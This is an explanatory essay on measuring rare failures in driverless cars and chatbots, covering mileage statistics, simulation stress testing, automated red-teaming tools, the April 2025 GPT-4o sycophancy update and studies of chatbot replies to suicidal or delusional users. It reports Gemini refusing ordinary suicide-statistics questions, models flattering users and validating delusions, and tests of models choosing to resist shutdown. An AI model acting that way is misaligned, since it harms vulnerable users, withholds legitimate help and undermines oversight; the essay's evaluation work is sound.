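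Other choices make the human benchmark too easy to beat. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, notes that the average includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety features. He calculated that Waymo would need about 20 years without a death to show parity with human drivers, assuming 50,000 paid rides a week, five to seven miles per ride and a requirement of 300 million miles. His calculation was correct for those assumptions, but the fleet has grown so much that it now drives 300 million miles in about a year and a half. His complaint that Waymo was claiming too early to save lives has held up better, at least for deaths. Waymo itself says that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on fatalities, and it does not report them separately.

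### Why less severe crashes give an answer sooner

The more often an event happens, the fewer miles are needed. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so a fleet with no failures needs only 3.9 million miles to show parity with humans on injuries and 1.6 million on crashes. Real fleets do have crashes, but frequent events still require fewer miles than rare ones. Over 271.3 million miles, human drivers in Waymo's areas would have about 57 crashes involving serious injury or death. A fleet that has far fewer can show that the difference isn't luck, which is how Waymo can report statistically significant reductions in injuries but not in deaths.

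Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths for this reason. He argued that seat belts and airbags stop many crashes from becoming fatal, and that driverless cars will still have them. That is reasonable for people inside the car, but it assumes that driverless cars have roughly the same mix of mild and severe crashes as human drivers. A car that avoided most minor scrapes but occasionally failed to detect a pedestrian at speed would have a low crash rate but a high death rate. Counting serious injuries is a sensible compromise, since they are much closer to deaths in severity and still common enough to measure.

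### Ten thousand clean conversations

The same formula applies to dialogue agents, with conversations in place of miles. If a developer tests 10,000 conversations and finds no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users has one conversation of the kind tested each week, that rate would produce 360,000 failures a week. To lower the upper limit to 1,000 failures a week, the developer would have to test 3.6 million conversations and find no failures.

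That number is easier to reach than it sounds, because a computer can run test conversations in parallel without hurting anyone. Judging the conversations is harder. If the grader, the person or model that decides whether a reply counts as a failure, catches only 80% of failures and finds none in 10,000 conversations, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3.75 in 10,000, or 450,000 failures a week. If the grader misses every failure of one type, the test sets no limit on that type, however many conversations it includes.

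### Where the assumptions break

The formula assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. Suppose the developer's 10,000 conversations leave out one kind that makes up 1% of use, such as conversations in a less common language. All the conversations of that kind could fail without changing the test result. The limit on the overall failure rate is then a little over 1%, or about 12 million failures a week instead of 360,000. Driving data can have similar gaps. Waymo acknowledges that the cities in its data get no appreciable snow, so even a billion more miles there would provide almost no evidence about driving in a Minnesota winter.

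The trials must also be independent. If a tester writes 100 prompts and makes 100 slight variations of each, variations of the same prompt will tend to pass or fail together. In the worst case, the 10,000 trials count as only 100, and the limit is 3% instead of 0.03%.

Cars that run the same software can fail together. Understanding AI reports that in April 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped all over Wuhan, China, some of them on freeways, apparently causing several crashes. A fleet can drive for a long time without such an event and then have many failures in one afternoon, so its failure-free miles are weaker evidence of safety than the same number of miles by drivers who fail independently.

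The third assumption, that the system stays the same, is the one developers break most often.

### What an update does to old evidence

Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases in most of its safety research because, it says, smaller groups would give less certain results. It adds that researchers often combine data on several manufacturers' emergency braking systems in the same way. Pooling is a fair way to measure the fleet's record so far. The safety of the latest release is a separate question, which Waymo says it answers by testing each release against set criteria.

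Answering that question with road miles alone would take a very long time. If the company replaced its software every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles. Even if a version caused no deaths, the statistical upper limit on its death rate would be about 18 per 100 million miles, 16 times the human rate.

Most updates leave most of the driving behaviour unchanged, so discarding all the evidence from before an update would be too strict. Bayesian statistics can give that evidence partial weight. It starts with a degree of belief about the failure rate, called a prior, and revises it as results come in. The software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini and Xingyu Zhao have worked on a cautious version in which engineers commit to as few prior beliefs as possible.

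Suppose that, before the new version drives a mile, its engineers can justify being 90% sure that its death rate is at most 1 per 100 million miles. They want to be 95% sure that it is at most 10. The cautious calculation takes the least favourable beliefs that fit the first statement. It puts the 90% at a rate of exactly 1 and the other 10% just above 10. If *θ* is the initial confidence, *r* the rate the engineers believe in and *L* the limit they want to show, then their confidence in the limit after *n* miles without a death is at least:

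*θ*e^−*rn* / (*θ*e^−*rn* + (1 − *θ*)e^−*Ln*)

This reaches 95% after 8.3 million miles, compared with 30 million miles under the zero-failure formula. For a stricter limit of 2 deaths per 100 million miles, the engineers need 75 million miles instead of 150 million. Old evidence therefore helps most in ruling out an update that made the car much worse, and a modest deterioration could go unnoticed for months.

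The saving depends on the engineers starting 90% sure. If they start only 50% sure, they need about 33 million miles for the looser limit, no fewer than if they ignored the past miles. Past miles can justify starting at 90% only if the engineers also have good reason to think the new version drives like the old one, such as a record of how often earlier updates introduced serious defects. Koopman's 20-year estimate generously assumed that no update ever introduces a new defect, and he said that real software does not work like that.

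### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

The zero-failure formula treats a test that nearly failed the same as one that never came close. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, try to use information about how close a model comes to failing. They call a query's chance of producing a harmful answer its elicitation probability, *p*, which may be above zero even for a query that the model normally refuses. Their method measures *p* for a small set of queries and predicts the highest values in a much larger set.

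They first convert each probability to a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above *ψ* becomes a straight line, *aψ* + *b*, when *ψ* is high enough. The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one query in *n* exceeds is the point where that share equals 1/*n*:

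*ψ*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

Since *a* is negative, the score rises with *n*. In terms of probability, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the worst elicitation probability by the same fraction. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, a factor of two-thirds. The next two exponents are −2.67 and −1.78, so the forecast is about 1 in 460 for the worst query in 10,000 and 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000.

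To test this, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared these with the results on much larger sets. In most of these experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate directly from the model's token probabilities. They also compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

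| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The typical forecast was more useful for a release decision than the average error of 1.7, a factor of about 50, suggests. Since 72% of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true worst-query value, a minority must have missed very badly. The method also underestimated the worst query, which is the more dangerous error, less often than the bell curve did (34% of the time, compared with 72%).

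Results were better in a more realistic experiment, in which the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. This required at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries.

Jones and colleagues also tried the method on ordinary use. They gave a model 100,000 system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was, for instance, to resist a shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose such an answer were off by 0.05 on average. A model's choice between two written options may not predict what it would do with real tools.

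The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the test. Extrapolating from 1,000 test queries to 1.2 billion conversations would require a factor of more than a million. The researchers think that reaching billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation than they did, but that seems optimistic for a line fitted to ten points. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, whereas real attackers change their wording when a model refuses. The method does not cover kinds of queries that the test didn't include.

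## Searching for driving failures in simulation

Simulated crashes hurt nobody, so testers can stage dangerous situations that a car might not encounter for years on the road. In the basic method, the tester describes a scenario with a set of numbers, such as the speed of a car that cuts in and how far ahead it does so. The simulator runs the scenario with the driving software controlling the virtual car. Each run gets a score for how close it came to a collision, and a selection rule picks the numbers for the next run.

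Scoring each simulation only as "crash" or "no crash" gives the search no guidance on what to try next until it finds its first crash. The smallest gap between the two vehicles provides guidance even when they don't collide. For example, if a cut-in two metres closer shrinks that gap from 6 m to 3 m, an even closer one is worth trying.

Testers can't run every combination of scenario parameters. Ten parameters with ten values each make ten billion scenarios, which would take over 300 years to run at one second each. Testers can instead write a catalogue of scenarios by hand, use a program to search for crashes, or sample scenarios in a way that also estimates the failure rate.

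### Waymo's catalogue

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a catalogue of scenarios that Waymo used before it began driverless rides in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. Every scenario starts with a surprising move by another road user, such as a driver running a red light. The test excludes sensor faults, which Waymo covers by other methods.

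Waymo's engineers combine types of road user, positions, manoeuvres and traffic controls, and drop combinations that can't produce a conflict. They check the rest against crash databases, dashcam footage and recordings from Waymo's own cars. For San Francisco, they also looked for ways the city differed from Chandler, the Phoenix suburb where the service already ran. Scenes with more than 20 pedestrians in ten seconds were 50 times as likely in San Francisco, so the engineers added scenarios in which someone breaks out of a crowd into the car's path. In another new scenario, a pedestrian jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck.

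Most of the scenarios began as sensor recordings from a closed track, where staff acted out each encounter at a safe distance. Engineers can then change the other road users' positions or speeds in simulation to make the conflict more urgent.

Some crashes are unavoidable, so Waymo runs each scenario a second time with a model of a human driver who is sober and watching the conflict. The model's response time is based on data from real drivers. Waymo simulates the model braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and counts the best of the three outcomes. No real person drives this well all the time, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, replacing the driver who had to respond with the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%.

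The San Francisco and Phoenix catalogue had over 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups. To pass, the car had to do at least as well as the model in every group, on both total collisions and collisions likely to cause serious injury. Kusano and colleagues report that it passed, but they give no collision counts for either driver, so outsiders can't tell by how much.

When a test driver takes over on the road, Waymo simulates what would have happened if the driver hadn't. Engineers reviewed 419 of the resulting simulated collisions in which another road user had started the conflict, and found that Waymo's scenario catalogue didn't cover 106 of them (25%). In 46 of those 106, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in an unfamiliar way. The engineers added new scenarios in response.

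The catalogue doesn't weight scenarios by how often they occur, so the result is a pass mark and not a crash rate. The catalogue's main advantage is that every release faces the same test. Waymo gives this as a reason for not choosing scenarios adaptively for this test. It looks for unknown failures with other methods, such as replaying recorded driving with new software.

### Adaptive stress testing

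Adaptive stress testing trains a program to cause crashes by the likeliest route. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, demonstrates it on a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph. At each moment, the program chooses how a pedestrian speeds up or turns and how much error to add to the car's sensor readings. It learns by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error guided by a numerical reward:

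- Each step costs a penalty, which is larger for less likely behaviour or sensor error.
- A run that ends without a collision costs 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian.
- A collision costs nothing further.

The crash that needs the fewest unusual events therefore gets the best total. Many versions use the logarithm of each step's probability as the penalty. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the steps are independent, the best-scoring crash is the most probable one.

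Koren and colleagues found crashes in all three of their set-ups, but the pedestrian was to blame in two of them. In the third, the car was at fault because its driving model ignored pedestrians until they had stepped into the road.

An engineer learns little from a crash in which a pedestrian walks into the side of the car. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) therefore counted a collision as a success for the search only if the car had first broken the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) driving rules. The car was blameless in most of the collisions found with the original score, but it had behaved improperly at some point in all of those found with the new one. Because the search tended to return the same crash repeatedly, they also tried rewarding it for finding crashes unlike its earlier ones.

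### A test on a commercial truck planner

Both crosswalk studies tested a car that used the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula for following traffic, so they did not show whether the method works on good driving software. Warner, Eddy and colleagues at Stanford University and the truck company Torc Robotics tried it on a commercial planner for driverless trucks in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In their scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway while the test program distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

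With randomly drawn errors, the commercial planner had no collisions in 2,000 runs, while the Intelligent Driver Model crashed in 40.1% of its runs. After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing made the commercial planner crash in 94.6% of 300 further runs. However, these collisions closely resembled one another and required much less likely errors than the collisions found by the other method in the study.

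That method uses a diffusion model, a type of neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples. It starts with random sequences of sensor errors, trains on the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together, generates new sequences, and repeats. It also had 1,000 training runs, and produced nine collisions in the next 300. In four of them, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. The other five were failures of the planner.

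Finding five avoidable collisions was useful because random testing had given the engineers nothing to fix. But 2,000 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 670, so the study doesn't establish that these failures are very rare, even under its own assumptions about sensor error.

Finding a failure is only the first step toward fixing it. Warner and colleagues grouped 300 crashes from adaptive stress testing into three typical patterns of sensor error, and replaying these patterns caused crashes again. In *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, Dawson and Fan (2023) go further by alternating between sampling likely failures and adjusting the design to withstand them. They tested this on systems such as drone swarms and power grids, but not on road vehicles.

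### Turning crashes into a failure rate

A 94.6% crash rate in a stress test obviously doesn't mean that the truck would crash that often on a highway. Importance sampling corrects for the deliberate choice of dangerous scenarios. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of scenario *x* in real traffic and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test. Let *C* be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. After *n* runs, the estimated failure rate is:

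(1/*n*) × Σ *C*ᵢ *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)

A scenario that the test makes 1,000 times as common as real traffic does therefore counts for only a thousandth of a failure.

Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000. With plain sampling, the relative error is about 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of failures, so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures, or about 10 million runs. Suppose instead that the runs are drawn from an ideal test distribution, where the car fails 10% of the time and the different failures occur in the same proportions as in reality. Each failure then has a weight of 0.00001/0.1, or 0.0001. The relative error after *n* runs is √(0.9/(0.1*n*)), which reaches 10% at 900 runs.

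Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, spent three weeks on a computer cluster using plain sampling to collect crashes between two cars at a simulated junction. In the hardest of their four set-ups, they needed 707.2 million runs to collect 1,028 failures. They used the samples as a reference for judging a diffusion model that generates failures from any starting position of the cars. Training that model for the hardest set-up took 16 hours on one consumer graphics card.

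Testers can't use the ideal distribution in practice, because they would already need to know where all the failures are. A poor distribution can produce badly misleading estimates. In the example above, suppose half of the real failures involve cyclists, but the test produces a cyclist failure only once in a million runs. A test of 900 runs will almost certainly miss these failures, so its estimate will be about half the true rate, and nothing in the results will reveal the error. If a cyclist failure does occur, its weight of 5 will raise the estimate to about 1 in 180.

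### Learning from weaker drivers

In 2018, Uesato and colleagues proposed a method that uses a neural network to predict failures, but a good agent fails too rarely to provide training examples. One of their agents, a simulated humanoid that had to stay upright, fell about once in 110,000 attempts after 300,000 training attempts. They therefore trained the predictor on failures from earlier in the agent's training, when it performed worse. This works if weak and strong agents tend to fail in the same situations.

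To find a failure, the method draws many starting conditions and runs the one with the highest predicted risk. To estimate a failure rate, it runs each condition with probability proportional to the square root of its predicted risk, then corrects for the uneven sampling with importance weights. The driving agent steered around randomly generated racetracks, and hitting a wall counted as a failure.

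| Task | Random testing | Guided testing | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one driving failure (median) | 1,000 runs | 5 runs | 198 times |
| Find one fall by the humanoid (median) | 110,000 runs | 33 runs | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the driving failure rate | 11,000 runs | 750 runs | 14 times |
| Estimate the humanoid's failure rate | 510,000 runs | 15,000 runs | 34 times |

An estimate counted as good enough if it fell within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. The savings are much smaller for estimating the failure rate than for finding a failure, because a search can stop at one failure but an estimate has to cover every common kind. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the finished agent fails in ways the weaker ones never did, which is a real concern for a car after an update.

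### Breaking a rare event into steps

Another approach treats a rare event as a series of more common ones. Suppose one run in ten brings two cars within 10 m of each other, one in ten of those brings them within 5 m, and so on. Five such steps lead to an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000, but each step is common enough to measure with relatively few runs.

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) replaces these hard thresholds with a gradual shift towards dangerous scenarios. The method follows the slope of the safety score to find worse scenarios. At each step, it also trains a neural network to reshape the samples so that neighbouring steps overlap more, which makes the estimate more accurate.

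They compared it with plain sampling at equal numbers of simulator runs, using 50,000 to 100,000 for the full method. The errors below are mean squared relative errors over ten trials. Plain sampling's error is inversely proportional to its number of runs, so the last column gives roughly how many times as many runs it would need to match the method.

| System | Failures per million runs | Error, plain sampling | Error, bridge sampling | Runs needed to match |
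|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill-climbing car | 16 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 2.6 times |
| Rocket landing, design 1 | 23 | 1.10 | 0.010 | 108 times |
| Rocket landing, design 2 | 240 | 0.087 | 0.0078 | 11 times |
| AttentionAgentRacer | about 25 | 1.09 | 0.23 | 5 times |
| WorldModelRacer | about 9.5 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 8 times |

The last two are learned agents that play a racing game from its images, and the saving for them was modest. Their results still support the critics' complaint about average scores, because the two agents had almost identical average rewards, 903 and 899, but one failed more than twice as often as the other.

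The hill-climbing car shows that a formally verified controller can fail under conditions its proof doesn't cover. Other researchers had proved that the controller would reach a required score from a range of positions if the car started at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, it fell short of that score in 16 of every million runs.

### Learned simulators and their errors

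Much of this research leaves out perception. The simulator gives the planner another vehicle's position with some random error added, and produces no camera images. A learned world model, which is a neural network trained on recorded driving, could generate this missing sensor data based on what the car does. Baidu's simulator, for example, is an AI model of the road environment.

*Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) points out that rare-event methods commonly rely on simplified models of chance, which can make the simulation less realistic. It instead searches directly over the paths of the surrounding vehicles, with a penalty for straying from normal traffic.

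A learned simulator is probably least accurate in the situations that a failure search is looking for, because its training recordings contain few crashes. Searches also exploit errors in any simulator. If a simulated pedestrian vanishes for half a second whenever two people overlap, a search program rewarded for collisions may well find that flaw, and the result will look like a failure of the car.

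Engineers can catch such false alarms by repeating the scenario on a test track. Failures that the simulator can't reproduce are more dangerous, because no simulated crash prompts anyone to check.

Before each driverless launch, Waymo checks its simulator by repeating about 70 simulated scenarios on a track with the same software, using mannequins as pedestrians and cyclists. The simulation must produce at least as many collisions as the track tests. In most scenarios, the simulated car must also be level with or ahead of the real one at the same moment, so that the simulation doesn't overstate how well the car brakes. Kusano and colleagues conclude that the simulator is conservative.

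This is good evidence, but it comes from the company itself and covers a small part of the catalogue. A real car can hit a mannequin safely but not another car, so the comparison leaves out collisions between vehicles. The collision totals could also match even if a simulator predicted five crashes in the wrong five scenarios.

### Failures that the score or the scenario leaves out

A search can vary only the conditions that the simulator has settings for. If there is no setting for water depth, the search cannot reveal that the car drives into floods. Waymo addresses this by using road experience to update the catalogue, as it did with the 106 missing cases. This is sensible, but it means that Waymo finds some gaps only after a car has met the situation on a real road.

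A score based on distance can also miss failures in which the car hits nothing, such as running a red light, passing a stopped school bus or driving into a construction zone.

Even a count of collisions can favour the wrong behaviour. In one group of Waymo's pedestrian scenarios, a new release had more simulated collisions than the old one. The old software had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new software braked earlier and harder. Waymo's staff examined the runs and judged the new behaviour more cautious, and since the release still met the criterion, they made no changes. Their judgement was probably right, but they could not have reached it from the collision count alone, which favoured the old software.

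The usual remedy is a better score. In adaptive stress testing, the tester decides which outcomes count as failures, so being more than a metre past the stop line on red can count as one. Warner and colleagues also counted near misses, in which the vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of colliding, and found ten in addition to the nine collisions. Defining failures this way works well for rules about position and time, but it is much harder to write a formula for obeying a police officer's hand signals.

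### How much depends on the assumed traffic

Every failure rate in this section depends on *p*(*x*), the assumed probability of each scenario, and a small error in *p*(*x*) can change the failure rate by a large factor. Suppose a car crashes only when a sensor error exceeds five standard deviations in one direction. If the errors follow a bell curve, this happens about 0.29 times per million readings. If the true spread is 10% wider than the tester assumed, it happens about 2.7 times per million, or nearly ten times as often. Running more simulations doesn't correct this, because they all use the same wrong assumption.

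Sinha and colleagues take the traffic distribution as known and warn that a gap between it and real traffic could lead to overconfidence. One response is to look for the worst failure rate across a range of plausible distributions. Warner and colleagues treat their error model as the largest error a sensor may have, and argue that any sensor within that limit should be at least as safe as the modelled one. But their model appears to draw a fresh error at each moment. A real sensor might place a vehicle one metre off in the same direction for several seconds, and a planner may perform worse with that than with larger errors that average out.

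Comparisons between two versions of the software are less sensitive to the assumed traffic, because both face the same traffic. A variant of Lee's framework looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another, which is useful for checking an update. The ranking of two versions can still change with the traffic if they fail in different situations. Sinha and colleagues' two racing agents failed in different ways, so a different mix of tracks could narrow or even reverse the gap between them.

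## Searching for failures in conversation

Testing a dialogue agent involves much the same steps as testing a car in simulation. Testers define a forbidden behaviour, produce conversations that might trigger it, collect the agent's replies, grade them and estimate how often the behaviour occurs. Grading is the hardest step, because nobody can measure the harm in a reply the way a simulator measures the gap between two cars.

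### From a forbidden behaviour to a rate

Anthropic's open-source tool Bloom automates the whole loop. The researcher describes a single behaviour, such as "delusional sycophancy". Sycophancy means flattering users or agreeing with them regardless of the facts, and the delusional kind means going along with beliefs that have no basis in reality. Bloom then works in four stages:

1. A model analyses the description and any example conversations to spell out what to measure.
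2. A model invents scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and a system prompt.
3. A model plays the user in a conversation with the model under test.
4. A judge model scores each conversation from 0 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears.

The result is an elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or higher. For delusional sycophancy, Anthropic reported 88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 0% for its own Claude Opus 4.5, with most GPT models between 9% and 52%. Each figure comes from three sets of 100 conversations.

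Like Wang and colleagues' certificates for conversations, these rates don't describe ordinary use, because the scenarios are meant to provoke the behaviour. By the 3/*n* rule, the failure rate in scenarios of the same kind could still be 1% after 300 conversations without a failure. In a test of another behaviour, Anthropic found that settings such as conversation length changed the rates but left the ranking of models largely the same.

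### Human red teams and automated auditors

In human red teaming, people play the users. A good tester can follow up on an odd reply and notice a problem nobody asked about, but people are slow and expensive. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez et al., 2022) used one language model to write test questions for another and a classifier to pick out offensive replies, and found tens of thousands of them.

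Newer tools test models through whole conversations. In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a researcher writes a short instruction and an "auditor" model acts it out with the model under test. In one example, the auditor plays a patient who believes their doctor is poisoning them but never says anything clearly implausible. The auditor can invent documents and software tools for the scene. It can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach, whereas a real user usually can't undo the effect of a first attempt. A judge model then scores the transcript on 36 dimensions by default.

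Anthropic first ran Petri with 111 instructions on 14 models, using five models as auditors and judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were roughly tied as the safest. There was slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own company, which is a good reason to use several judges.

This kind of search has become cheap enough that cost is no longer a good reason to skip it. For *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025), Tim Hua had the model Grok-4 talk to each of 11 models while playing users who were becoming psychotic. Grok-4 sent 12 messages in each conversation and then graded the replies. The run cost about $100.

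*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) builds simulated users by pairing a clinical condition with something the user wants from the agent. One simulated user has depression and gradually tries to make the agent their main source of emotional support. Another wants the agent to endorse giving up work and relationships.

Somebody still has to think of a behaviour before the search can look for it. Anthropic found that models were not very good at inventing test strategies from scratch, and that Petri worked best with specific instructions from people. As in driving simulation, the search can miss a danger that nobody thought to include.

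### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's tests.

In post-training, OpenAI rates a model's responses with several reward signals. The April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

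The company checked updates in four ways:

- Automated evaluations covered maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results for this update generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations, which could block a release, dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. They also covered answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health.
- Expert testers spent time talking to the model. Some of them said that its behaviour felt slightly off.
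- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and their usage, and they seemed to like it.

None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour already discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI's researchers were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. During hands-on testing, some experts were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

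The A/B test was a particularly poor check on this update because it relied partly on the same kind of user rating that the training now used as a reward. If people tend to give flattery a thumbs-up, this distorts both the training and the test.

OpenAI then trusted good quantitative results over the vague doubts of a few testers, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

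OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even if it lacked firm numbers on them. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some launches and promised to announce subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The episode is a strong example for the industry's critics. OpenAI ran many tests but had no release test for a failure described in its own rules, and more of the same tests would not have helped. OpenAI replies that no company can predict every problem and that real use helps reveal the subtle ones. Real use revealed this problem within three days, but by then the update had already reached ChatGPT's users.

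### Questions about suicide

McBain and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots answer questions about suicide in line with clinicians' views of the risk. They wrote 30 questions, and 13 clinical experts sorted them into five levels of risk. In 2024 the researchers asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each question 100 times, according to Live Science's *'Extremely alarming': ChatGPT and Gemini respond to high-risk questions about suicide*. PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* reports that two team members then classified every reply as direct or not. A direct reply gave specific information related to the question.

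| Risk of the question | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100% direct | 100% direct | 25% direct |
| High | 78% | 69% | 20% |
| Very high | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The chatbots handled the most dangerous questions well. In a Harvard Gazette interview, *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025), one of the researchers called that result "quite reassuring". The chatbots had trouble with questions in the middle of the risk scale. Psychiatric News (2025) reported that ChatGPT directly answered 73% of low-risk questions and a slightly higher share of high-risk ones.

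Gemini's caution also has a drawback. Gemini gave no direct answer to three-quarters of the very-low-risk queries, which included requests for ordinary suicide statistics that a student or a worried parent may have good reason to make.

Asking each question 100 times shows how consistent a model is, but the 3,000 replies per model cover only 30 questions. Each question also came with no earlier conversation to suggest who was asking. Later studies tested newer models in longer conversations, so they are not direct repeats of this one.

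### Delusions in long conversations

For *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) wrote 16 scripts of 12 user messages each. In every script, a user moves from loneliness or curiosity to a fixed delusion and then to a harmful plan. The user states the delusion and the plan openly in half of the scripts and hides them behind requests that sound harmless in the other half.

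Every script was run on eight models, with GPT-4o mini as the grader. In 51 of the 128 conversations (40%), the model never suggested that the user seek help or support. Claude Sonnet 4 failed this way in one of its 16 conversations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. Taken together, the models did significantly worse on the scripts with hidden intentions.

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent the same 30 messages, one a day, to 15 models. The simulated user starts out stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and gradually becomes psychotic. Four trained psychology students rated how each model understood the situation, and the researchers recorded when each model advised the user to step away from the chatbot.

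| Models | First clear sign of treating it as a mental-health problem | Days with advice to step away |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | Days 3 to 6 | 23 to 28 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | Days 7 and 14 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 3, 4 and 4.1, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Days 21 to 26 | 0 to 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | Never | 0 |

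Both GPT-5.1 models recognised the crisis and then carried on as the user's companion. Sterna and colleagues also fault Claude Haiku 4.5 for the opposite error of treating mild early experiences as an illness. A test that simply counts warnings would miss this second error, because more warnings are not always better.

Claude Sonnet 4 was the safest of eight models in Au Yeung and colleagues' test, but among the four worst of 15 in Sterna and colleagues' test. The slower script may have been harder for it, or the human raters may have been stricter than GPT-4o mini. Some of the difference could also be due to chance, because Sterna and colleagues ran only one conversation per model. A company that relied on either test alone could make the wrong decision about the model.

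Researchers also disagree about how a long conversation history affects a model. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) tested five models at different points in one escalating conversation. 404 Media reports that these points were the first message, 50 turns and the full 116 turns. As the conversation grew, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to get worse, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly.

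In tests based on real conversations, however, a newer model, GPT-5.4, supported delusions more often when it was given more of the earlier conversation. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used chat histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. Each model received a conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply, which a grader based on GPT-5.1 checked for 16 behaviours. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 extra messages of history.

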